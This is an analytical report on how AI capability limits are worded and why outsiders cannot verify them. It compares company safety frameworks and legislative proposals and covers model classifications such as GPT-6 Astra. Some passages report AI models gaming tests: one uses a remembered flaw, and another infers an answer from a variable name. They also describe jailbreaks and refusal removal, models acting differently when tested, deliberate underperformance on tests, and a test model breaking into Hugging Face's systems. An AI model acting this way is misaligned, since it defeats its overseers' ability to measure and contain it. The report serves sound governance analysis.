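# Setting limits on AI capabilities that outsiders cannot verify: standards in words or numerical thresholds

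## What a capability limit contains and why it is hard to check

A capability limit is a commitment not to build, train further or deploy an AI system beyond a stated level of ability, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. AI developers have put such limits in their own policies since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 legislators and company heads proposed limits for the whole industry. The abilities range from helping someone make a biological weapon to outperforming people at most intellectual work. Companies have trouble measuring these abilities in their own models, and outsiders have more trouble because they usually see only the finished product.

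Suppose that two companies promise not to release any model that could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, and each tests its models in private. One company tests a new model, decides that it falls just short of the line, and releases it. Its rival cannot tell whether the model did fall short, whether the tests were too easy, or whether the company interpreted "walk a novice through" more leniently than the rival would have. If the rival suspects that the model crossed the line, it may start to see keeping its own promise as giving a competitor an advantage.

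In its essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complained of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gave the example of its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The same day, Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, announced that his company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). As far as the two announcements show, each company had only the other's word that it had held back its work.

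### If-then commitments

Most of the limits now in force are set in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish to tie levels of capability to required safeguards ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, identifies two components in these policies. The company states in advance the level of capability at which it would be too dangerous to continue without further protection, and it commits to adding that protection when a model reaches that level, or to pausing if the protection looks inadequate. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 sixteen companies promised to write similar policies.

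Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the general form an if-then commitment. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to get them ready. X is the "tripwire capability". Part of the attraction is political, because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what should happen if it arrives.

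Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. There are two ways around a model's refusal to help. Users can "jailbreak" the model by finding patterns of dialogue that get it to comply with requests it normally refuses, and anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo the refusal training. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may therefore deploy it only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store the weights only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means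 pausing development at the first warning signs, before a model reaches the tripwire.

### The parts of a limit

That example contains, more or less explicitly, everything that a capability limit needs.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | In Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Whose models, and whether alone or in combination | Any model of a developer that adopts the rule or falls under it |
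| Level | How much ability is too much | Enough to give a malicious actor a substantial chance of success |
| Way of determining the level | Which tests or judgments, under what conditions | Testing that the adopter has to design |
| Duty that follows | Whether to restrict use, secure the weights, stop deploying or stop training | Deploy and store only under the two safeguards |
| Release condition | What the developer must show before passing the limit | Both safeguards are in place |
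| Judge | Who decides that a model has reached the level, or met the condition | The company, or a regulator |

Drafters tend to focus on the level and give less attention to the other parts of a limit, such as which system it covers. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, and points out that several models might each stay under a threshold but exceed it together. People can also attach tools to a model after its release or give it more computing time per question, so a limit on "the model" that doesn't account for these additions is weaker than it looks.

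A company's duty can also vary with the risk level. Under the OpenAI framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could not deploy a model still rated "high" for some risk after safeguards, and could neither deploy nor further develop one still rated "critical". The limit on development is much harder to check, because deployment is more or less public, while development happens inside the company and a rival may not hear of it for months.

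If a limit doesn't say who judges whether a model has crossed it, the developer judges by default. Company frameworks mostly leave developers to classify their own models. Kasirzadeh worries about false negatives, in which a developer sincerely places a dangerous model in a safe category because it has too narrow an idea of the possible threats or looks at each model in isolation. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's proposals for legislation would provide for independent testers and give government the authority to block unsafe models. OpenAI's essay leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what part governments might play, as the Greek outlet InfoCom observed in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

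### Ceilings and conditional limits

An if-then commitment is a conditional limit: the developer may pass the level once the safeguards are good enough. An absolute ceiling has no release condition at all. Public debate often runs the two together, and one American bill contains both. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose that no person or entity may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, ever. They also propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause is conditional, since it ends when the agency is ready. The ban stays. (The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).)

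The two camps disagree about whether any safeguard could ever be good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks a halt is infeasible and also undesirable, because the benefits of AI would be lost and authoritarian states might develop it first. He wants thresholds that developers must earn the right to pass. Representative Greg Casar replied the same night that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Someone could agree with Amodei that safe development is possible and still side with Casar, if they doubt that anybody could tell adequate safeguards from inadequate ones in time.

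A ceiling seems easier to check than a conditional limit. Under either, inspectors must determine whether the system is above the level, but under a conditional limit they must also determine whether the safeguards meet the condition, and safeguards are not obviously easier to inspect than abilities. The advantage is smaller if the level is vague. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence, in part, as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An inspector would have to decide which humans to compare the system with, how broad the range must be, and what counts as an easy modification.

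OpenAI's essay proposes something between a ceiling and a conditional limit. It would cap how far superintelligence may exceed people, but the cap could change as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. Which of the two it is in practice depends on whether anyone writes down what would change the cap.

### The same limit in words and in numbers

Ceilings and conditional limits alike can come in words or in figures. A sufficiency standard is a limit or condition stated in words that someone must judge, such as "able to give significant help to a novice" or "sufficient safeguards". A numerical threshold is a limit stated as a value on a named measure, such as a test score or the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Take the promise from the opening example. As a sufficiency standard it might read:

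> The company will not deploy a model that can give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon until it has sufficient safeguards against that use.

With numerical thresholds (the figures here are invented) it might read:

> The company will not deploy a model that scores above 60 percent on test T, under protocol P, until expert testers obtain restricted answers from it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

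Under British government guidance, which Pistillo quotes, thresholds should be such that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. The version in words does badly by this test. Pistillo reports the criticism that observers could reasonably differ over a similar phrase in OpenAI's framework, "meaningfully improved assistance". The version in figures does well if T and P are themselves precise.

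The observers agree only on a score, though. In terms that Kasirzadeh borrows from the social sciences, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results across evaluators and contexts, and valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. Test T might be highly reliable but have poor validity, because a model could answer written questions about pathogens very well and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. T is a proxy, something people measure in place of the capability that matters.

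*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats capability as an indirect proxy for risk and training compute as a cruder one, since better algorithms can produce a high-risk system with less computation than people used to think necessary. A test score is therefore a proxy for a capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. If either proxy is poor, a company can keep exactly to the numerical limit it promised without protecting anyone.

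### Three reasons why outsiders cannot check

In this report, a limit is unverifiable when outsiders cannot check it with the access and methods they have, even if the developer can measure the capability. Verifiability therefore depends on who is checking, and a limit can be unverifiable for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

One cause is that no agreed measure of the capability exists. The second half of the Sanders and Casar definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can test for this by letting a system try. An inspector would have to infer it from other abilities, such as long-range planning or breaking into computers, and would need a theory of how those abilities combine. Kasirzadeh makes the same point about catastrophic risk in general, which cannot be observed directly, so any rating of it depends on a model linking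 it to things that can be. Two inspectors with different models could examine the same system, with full access to the company, and reach opposite conclusions. Access alone does not help with this problem, because the inspectors also need to agree on what would count as evidence, preferably before they see the results.

A limit can also be hard to check because only the developer can run the measure, even when the measure is good. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared limits. However, the values come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom. Access would solve this problem, because an outsider with the model, the dataset and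 the code could run the calculation again. A company is unlikely to give these to a rival, so in practice the access has to go to an intermediary. Amodei argues for evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

An embedded evaluator could confirm that OpenAI reports its own figure accurately, but this would not show that the figure means the same thing at another company. Pachocki concedes that developers use different evaluation datasets, in a list of caveats that Mint reprinted in *What is perplexity metric*. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed threshold than OpenAI's models. Two companies that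 want to hold each other to one number would therefore still lack an agreed measure, even if every individual figure were honest.

The remaining cause is the hardest to remove. Even when outsiders have both the measure and the means to run it, their result may depend on how they ran it. Much of the difference comes from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools or further training. Suppose three teams give the same weapons test to the same model. One asks the questions plainly and meets refusals, another uses a jailbreak and gets answers, and the third, which has the weights, trains the refusals away and scores higher still. Only the third result is much evidence of what a thief with the weights could do, and a fourth team might score even higher. Kasirzadeh observes that the success of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers,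 depends heavily on the testers' expertise and creativity, and that passing such a test does not fully guarantee safety.

Capability tests err mostly by missing abilities that a model has. Unless the test answers leaked, a high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score shows only that these testers did not find it with these methods. An outsider can therefore catch a company breaking its limit far more easily than confirm that the company is keeping it, and the nervous rival in the opening example wanted confirmation.

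Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes low scores even harder to interpret because it can change how the model behaves. A model that recognizes a weapons test might do worse on it than it would for a real user, and one that recognizes a test of its safeguards might behave better. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve. Pachocki is well placed to make this forecast, but it does not measure how far off test results already are.

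Access helps with this last group of problems but does not solve them. An outsider who can retrain the model will draw out more of its abilities than one who can only type questions, and an outsider who can study the model in ordinary use can compare its behavior there with its behavior in tests. But even the developer, which has all of this access, can fail to draw out an ability that its model has.

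## Stating the limit in words

A sufficiency standard is easy to write, because most readers think they know what "significant help to a novice" means, but it is harder to apply. Suppose an evaluator must check a new model against a promise not to deploy anything that gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. She has to work out who counts as a novice, which weapons the promise covers, what the novice could have done without the model, and how much help is significant. If a colleague disagrees with her, she also needs to know whose view prevails.

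### Five choices for the drafter

A drafter can settle much of this in advance, starting with whom the model helps. A model may be very useful to an undergraduate and useless to a professor of virology, or the other way round, so a standard that names no actor lets a company test whichever one gives the result it prefers. The drafter also has to specify the harm, since copying a known pathogen is a different task from designing a new one. The standard needs a baseline too, meaning what the same person could do without the model. Otherwise, a model that recites a textbook counts as helping. The degree of help is the hardest part to specify, and drafters usually settle for an adjective. Finally, the standard has to name who decides whether a model has crossed the limit.

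With all five filled in, the promise might read (the wording is invented):

> The company will not deploy a model if a panel it does not employ finds that the model would make a science graduate with no laboratory experience much more likely to produce a known pathogen capable of killing thousands, compared with the same graduate using textbooks and a search engine.

Evaluators must still judge what counts as "much more likely," but they now know what kind of study would help. They can give one group of graduates the model and another group the textbooks, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. If two evaluators still disagree after seeing the results, they will be disagreeing about whether the difference between the groups is large enough.

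### The wording in force

OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced a rewrite in August, but no new version seems to have come out by early December.

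The framework has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model. The framework defines each level separately for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

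Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary from April 2026, gives the definition of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* paraphrases the version of CB-2 that took effect in May 2026. The table compares the two companies' wording on the drafter's choices, except the choice of judge.

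| Level | Actor | Harm | Baseline | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model with no human intervention | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full production cycle of a regulated or novel one | None stated | Enables the expert, or completes the cycle itself |
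| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | None stated | Cyber operations at scale | "Existing bottlenecks" | Removes them, "including by automating" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model, alone or with only a high-level goal | Working attacks on hardened targets | None stated | Finds and carries them out |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with catastrophic potential | None in the definition | "Significantly help" |
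| Anthropic, CB-2 (paraphrase) | None stated | Novel weapons, developed from end to end | World-leading specialists | Can functionally substitute for them |

OpenAI's biological High level is the most complete of these. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the cybersecurity High level "pretty vague" and objects that it requires "automating", when AI might massively boost human hackers well before it automates their work. But the phrase "including by automating" could also be read as allowing other ways of removing bottlenecks. Both readings are reasonable, and whether a model that only makes hackers much faster counts as High depends on which one OpenAI adopts.

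The levels for AI research are closer to numerical thresholds. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. One of the two ways to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. This Critical test still depends on someone deciding what counts as a generation, and OpenAI itself calls it a lagging indicator. A model can meet it only after several months of the acceleration that the limit was meant to guard against.

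Google DeepMind (2025) sets critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2025 it sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that warrant its strictest governance and mitigations. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains. The company applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, so misjudging exactly where the level lies matters less. It also makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which are also judgments in words.

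### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The way OpenAI classified its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows what happens when a company has to apply such wording. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and build working zero-day exploits, from the mildest to the most severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it can do so "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defenses.)
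- It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The night before, it had concluded, based on experts' assessments and internal test results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capability. This is a weaker finding than "the model is Critical", but OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use in which the model acted as an agent, including in training. Tests often miss abilities, so a developer that waits for proof will tend to act late. That makes "cannot rule out" a sensible trigger for precautions.

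OpenAI published the verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), based partly on benchmark scores. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted that result because, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model failed on one task to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

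Trials on real software provided more telling evidence. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal, and limited their interventions to ensuring safety and validating results. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the public release's defenses. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

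A strict reader could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra did not meet the first condition and should stay at High. The condition refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert trials that OpenAI describes covered a browser and an operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", but people noticed the missing defenses and set the follow-up task. The outside testing firm Irregular found Astra much stronger than its predecessor. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on Irregular's main test, compared with 34 for the predecessor, and its solutions included attacks through unknown flaws in phones, browsers and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. When OpenAI announced the verdict, it paraphrased the first condition and wrote that Astra can do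 all this "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than no human intervention.

OpenAI probably chose correctly, since wrongly calling a model High could do far more harm than the delay caused by wrongly calling it Critical. Still, the wording did not settle the question, and a company with a tighter schedule could have defended the opposite answer.

OpenAI made the decision internally. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For Astra, the group recommended finding the safeguards sufficient for a public launch, and the leadership determined that they were.

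An outsider could have checked some of this. Several of the benchmarks are public, and the makers of the affected software, who received reports of the flaws, could confirm that the flaws were real but not how little help the model had in finding them. OpenAI withheld the names of the products, with good reason, because they might still be open to attack. It also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, so most outsiders could not have repeated the trials even after the release.

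The judgment about safeguards was even harder to check, because OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report behind it. The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical cyber models until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. By September it had paused some training runs, set new security requirements and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Those requirements may have been the Critical standard, but the published framework contains no such standard to compare them with, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company met the condition.

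### Claude Opus 5.5: above CB-1, below CB-2

Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and these two judgments need different kinds of evidence. A company needs only convincing cases of significant help to conclude that a model has reached CB-1, and if it is wrong, it has applied unnecessary protections. To rule out CB-2, it has to conclude that the model could not stand in for a world-leading specialist. If that conclusion is wrong, the company has classed a dangerous model as a less dangerous one.

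The finding about CB-2 is also much harder to test, because evaluators can safely test only pieces of the process and have to infer the rest. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with its biological Critical level. For Astra, it used stand-in tasks, such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function, and set pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below every mark, with 0.40 against 0.60 on the protein test, for example. OpenAI conceded that setting the marks was difficult and called its approach preliminary. A company can have good reason to think that a model is below such a level, but it cannot observe this directly.

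Evidence for CB-1 can also be indirect. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic considered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, likely to have crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. The threshold, however, concerns people with basic training. A model that helps experts plausibly helps novices too, but novices may lack the background to use advice that an expert finds valuable, so the evaluator has to judge separately how much the model would help them.

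CB-2, the upper threshold, used to refer to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now refers to substituting for world-leading expertise, and ConductAtlas records that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. On a plain reading, the new version is harder to reach, because a model could greatly help a team of competent experts without replacing the best specialist in the world. An outsider would need Anthropic's evidence to settle whether a given model falls between the two versions.

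At least the minimum duty does not depend on this distinction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits to applying a set of protections called ASL-3 when a model reaches the company's chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers that screen conversations, controls on who may bypass them, and security for the model's weights. Outsiders can test the classifiers by attacking them, which is easier than establishing what the model could do without them.

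### A limit relative to people

The levels so far concern particular harms. OpenAI's essay of 30 November, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes a much more loosely worded limit on general ability. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

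OpenAI justifies the first principle by arguing that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people intend, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to cap ability itself, whatever the safeguards. The second principle is an ordinary conditional limit. The essay suggests that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why.

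Altman and Brockman rightly admit that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but they do not say whose. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also leave open where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anyone turning "how smart relative to people" into a standard would have to say which people. The comparison could be with an average adult, the leading expert in each field, or an organization of a thousand specialists, and a system might be far above the first and below the last. They would also have to define "smart", because a system can be superhuman at finding software flaws and mediocre at running a laboratory. A limit on the average of a system's abilities could allow it to be dangerously strong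 at one of them, while a limit on its strongest ability would rule out even a chess program.

A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a unit for measuring the gap, and there is no agreed unit for general intelligence. The essay favors perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, for setting capability thresholds, but it gives no perplexity value for people to serve as a baseline. It also does not specify whether the limit applies to one copy of a model or to thousands of copies working together.

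The most awkward word may be "evolving", since the limits may rise with human capabilities. If those capabilities are only people's own abilities, the limits will hardly move. If they include what people can do with AI tools, every better tool raises the permitted level of AI. A drafter could close this loophole by comparing AI with people who work without it, although such people may become hard to find.

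The proposal still has some value. The essay sets out principles rather than a draft rule, and rival companies may find it easier to agree that there should be a limit before they argue about where to set it. OpenAI says that society has to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But until somebody settles the comparison, rivals could not prove that a company had broken the first principle.

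### How vague the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on vagueness in company policies. The team, from SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for every score. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

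Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. To show that higher scores were possible, the team calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

Companies lose points in these scores for leaving things out as well as for being vague. The scores don't measure how companies behave. The authors say they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria build on an earlier proposal led by one of the authors, and someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would weight them differently. I would not make much of the difference between, say, 18 and 22 percent.

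Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. Most attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its commitments. If a large developer violates its own framework, California can now fine it up to $1 million, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vaguer commitments will make violations harder to show.

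### What words can do that a score cannot

The paper concedes that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. A stronger argument for words is that a drafter who describes the danger does not have to guess in advance how it will show up, as one who writes a test into the limit must. Astra found two unreported flaws during a test of exploiting reported ones. A limit stated purely as a success rate on that test would have counted these as just two more passes. Because the standard concerned the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, OpenAI could count the discovery as direct evidence.

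A limit stated in words can also stay the same when the tests change. By the time OpenAI evaluated Astra, it had retired two of the tests it had used for the High cyber level, because models were scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. It also dropped a biology test that required the model to pick out working proteins without knowing how many there were, after noticing that some versions of the model had inferred the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". The definitions of High and Critical stayed the same. If the limits had been scores on those tests, OpenAI would have had to revise them each time, and revising a limit shared with rivals would have required the rivals' consent.

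A standard in words is also harder to game. A company can comply with a numerical limit while the underlying danger remains, either by training a model to do badly on the test or by leaving the material it covers out of the training data. The company would find it harder to argue that a model doesn't give novices significant help when it has just helped one make a weapon. But this advantage holds only in clear cases, and most of the cases companies face will be unclear.

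### How a standard fails

A standard can weaken without any change in its wording if the baseline moves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon, and that three successive models raise it to 4, 6 and 8 percent. An evaluator who regards a tripling as "meaningful" will stop the second model if she compares it with the 2021 tools. If she compares each model with the best tool already available, the chance rises by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.33, and she will pass all three, even though together they quadruple the novice's chance.

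OpenAI avoids this by fixing its biological baseline at 2021, but the comparison becomes more artificial every year as fewer people remember how to work with the tools of 2021. The 2024 baseline for AI research has a different drawback, since only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024.

The baseline can also move if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, because OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the rival had done so, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. These restrictions are serious, but they depend on OpenAI knowing what safeguards its rival uses, which its own essay says it often cannot find out. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors,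 and warned that these companies could weaken their standards together.

Undefined adjectives cause problems mostly in the release condition. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards stand behind the refusals, so this figure alone cannot show whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework does not say what combination would be enough, so even someone with all of OpenAI's data would not know what result should have stopped the release. The forum critic had complained about this in 2025, saying that the kinds of safeguard were fine but that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

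All of this matters more when the people judging have a stake in the answer, as they do at OpenAI, which earns money by releasing models. Few companies have strong internal checks on such decisions. In the SaferAI study, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company's determinations about whether protections are sufficient at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit the company to a review.

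The Astra verdict counts against the most cynical view, since OpenAI gave its own model the rating that brought the heaviest duties. But a company can also misjudge its model in good faith. In July, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The new monitoring had not been running on that model. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

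## Stating the limit as a number: compute, test scores, task length and risk

The obvious way to make a word such as "meaningful" precise is to replace it with a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that the phrase "meaningful uplift" points to a real danger, but that nobody can enforce it consistently until someone quantifies it. Choosing the right quantity is difficult. Apart from log-perplexity, which OpenAI now favors, drafters have mostly tried four quantities.

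| Number | What someone counts | Who can count it | Connection to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations during training | The developer, closely; outsiders, roughly | Remote: more computation tends to produce a more able model |
| Test score | Share of set tasks that the model completes | Anyone with the model and the test | Depends on how far the tasks resemble the dangerous work |
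| Time horizon | Length, in human working time, of the tasks a model can complete | A tester with the model and many tasks timed on people | Shows how long a job the model can manage, mostly in software |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Nobody directly; experts estimate it | Direct |

### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for every token, or piece of text, that the model processes:

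> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^25 operations, or FLOP. This figure can be checked against the hardware: 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, perform about 6.2 × 10^25. The developer has all these figures in its records. An outsider might learn how many chips a company owns, but would also need to know how many were used to train this model and for how long.

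The invented model falls between the two compute thresholds that lawmakers have set. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also uses 10^26, according to TensorFeed, and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

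Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a developer can forecast compute early, before there is a model to test. A limit on compute can therefore stop a company from starting to build a dangerous model, whereas a limit on test scores lets the company build it and find out afterwards that it is dangerous.

But the same authors call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, and one problem is deciding which operations count. A company might train a huge model, use its answers to train a small one, and report only the second run. The count also leaves out operations that a model uses after training, although they can matter a great deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated corporate network in which models got up to 59 percent better results, without further training, when testers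 raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. The improvement showed no sign of leveling off.

A fixed cap on training compute also becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose a legislature caps training at 10^26 operations, and algorithms become three times more efficient each year. After two years, a developer that stays at the cap can build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 operations when the law passed, a 9-fold increase in effective compute. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the increase is 36-fold, to 3.6 × 10^27 operations.

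The legislature could lower the cap on a schedule. To hold effective compute at its starting level, it would have to cut the cap after two years to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in the slower case (a factor of 3 a year) or 2.8 × 10^24 in the faster one (a factor of 6). Those caps differ by a factor of 4, which would grow to 32 after five years. Both rates are plausible round figures, but I would not write either into a law, because nobody knows the true rate well enough to choose between them. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance, so the estimate depends on which measure of performance they pick. Developers also keep many of the relevant details private, and some improvements may help only very large training runs.

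As companies spend more on training, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

### Test scores

Most developers state the limit in words and use tests as evidence when judging whether a model has reached it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI's and Magic's policies for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks (standard tests).

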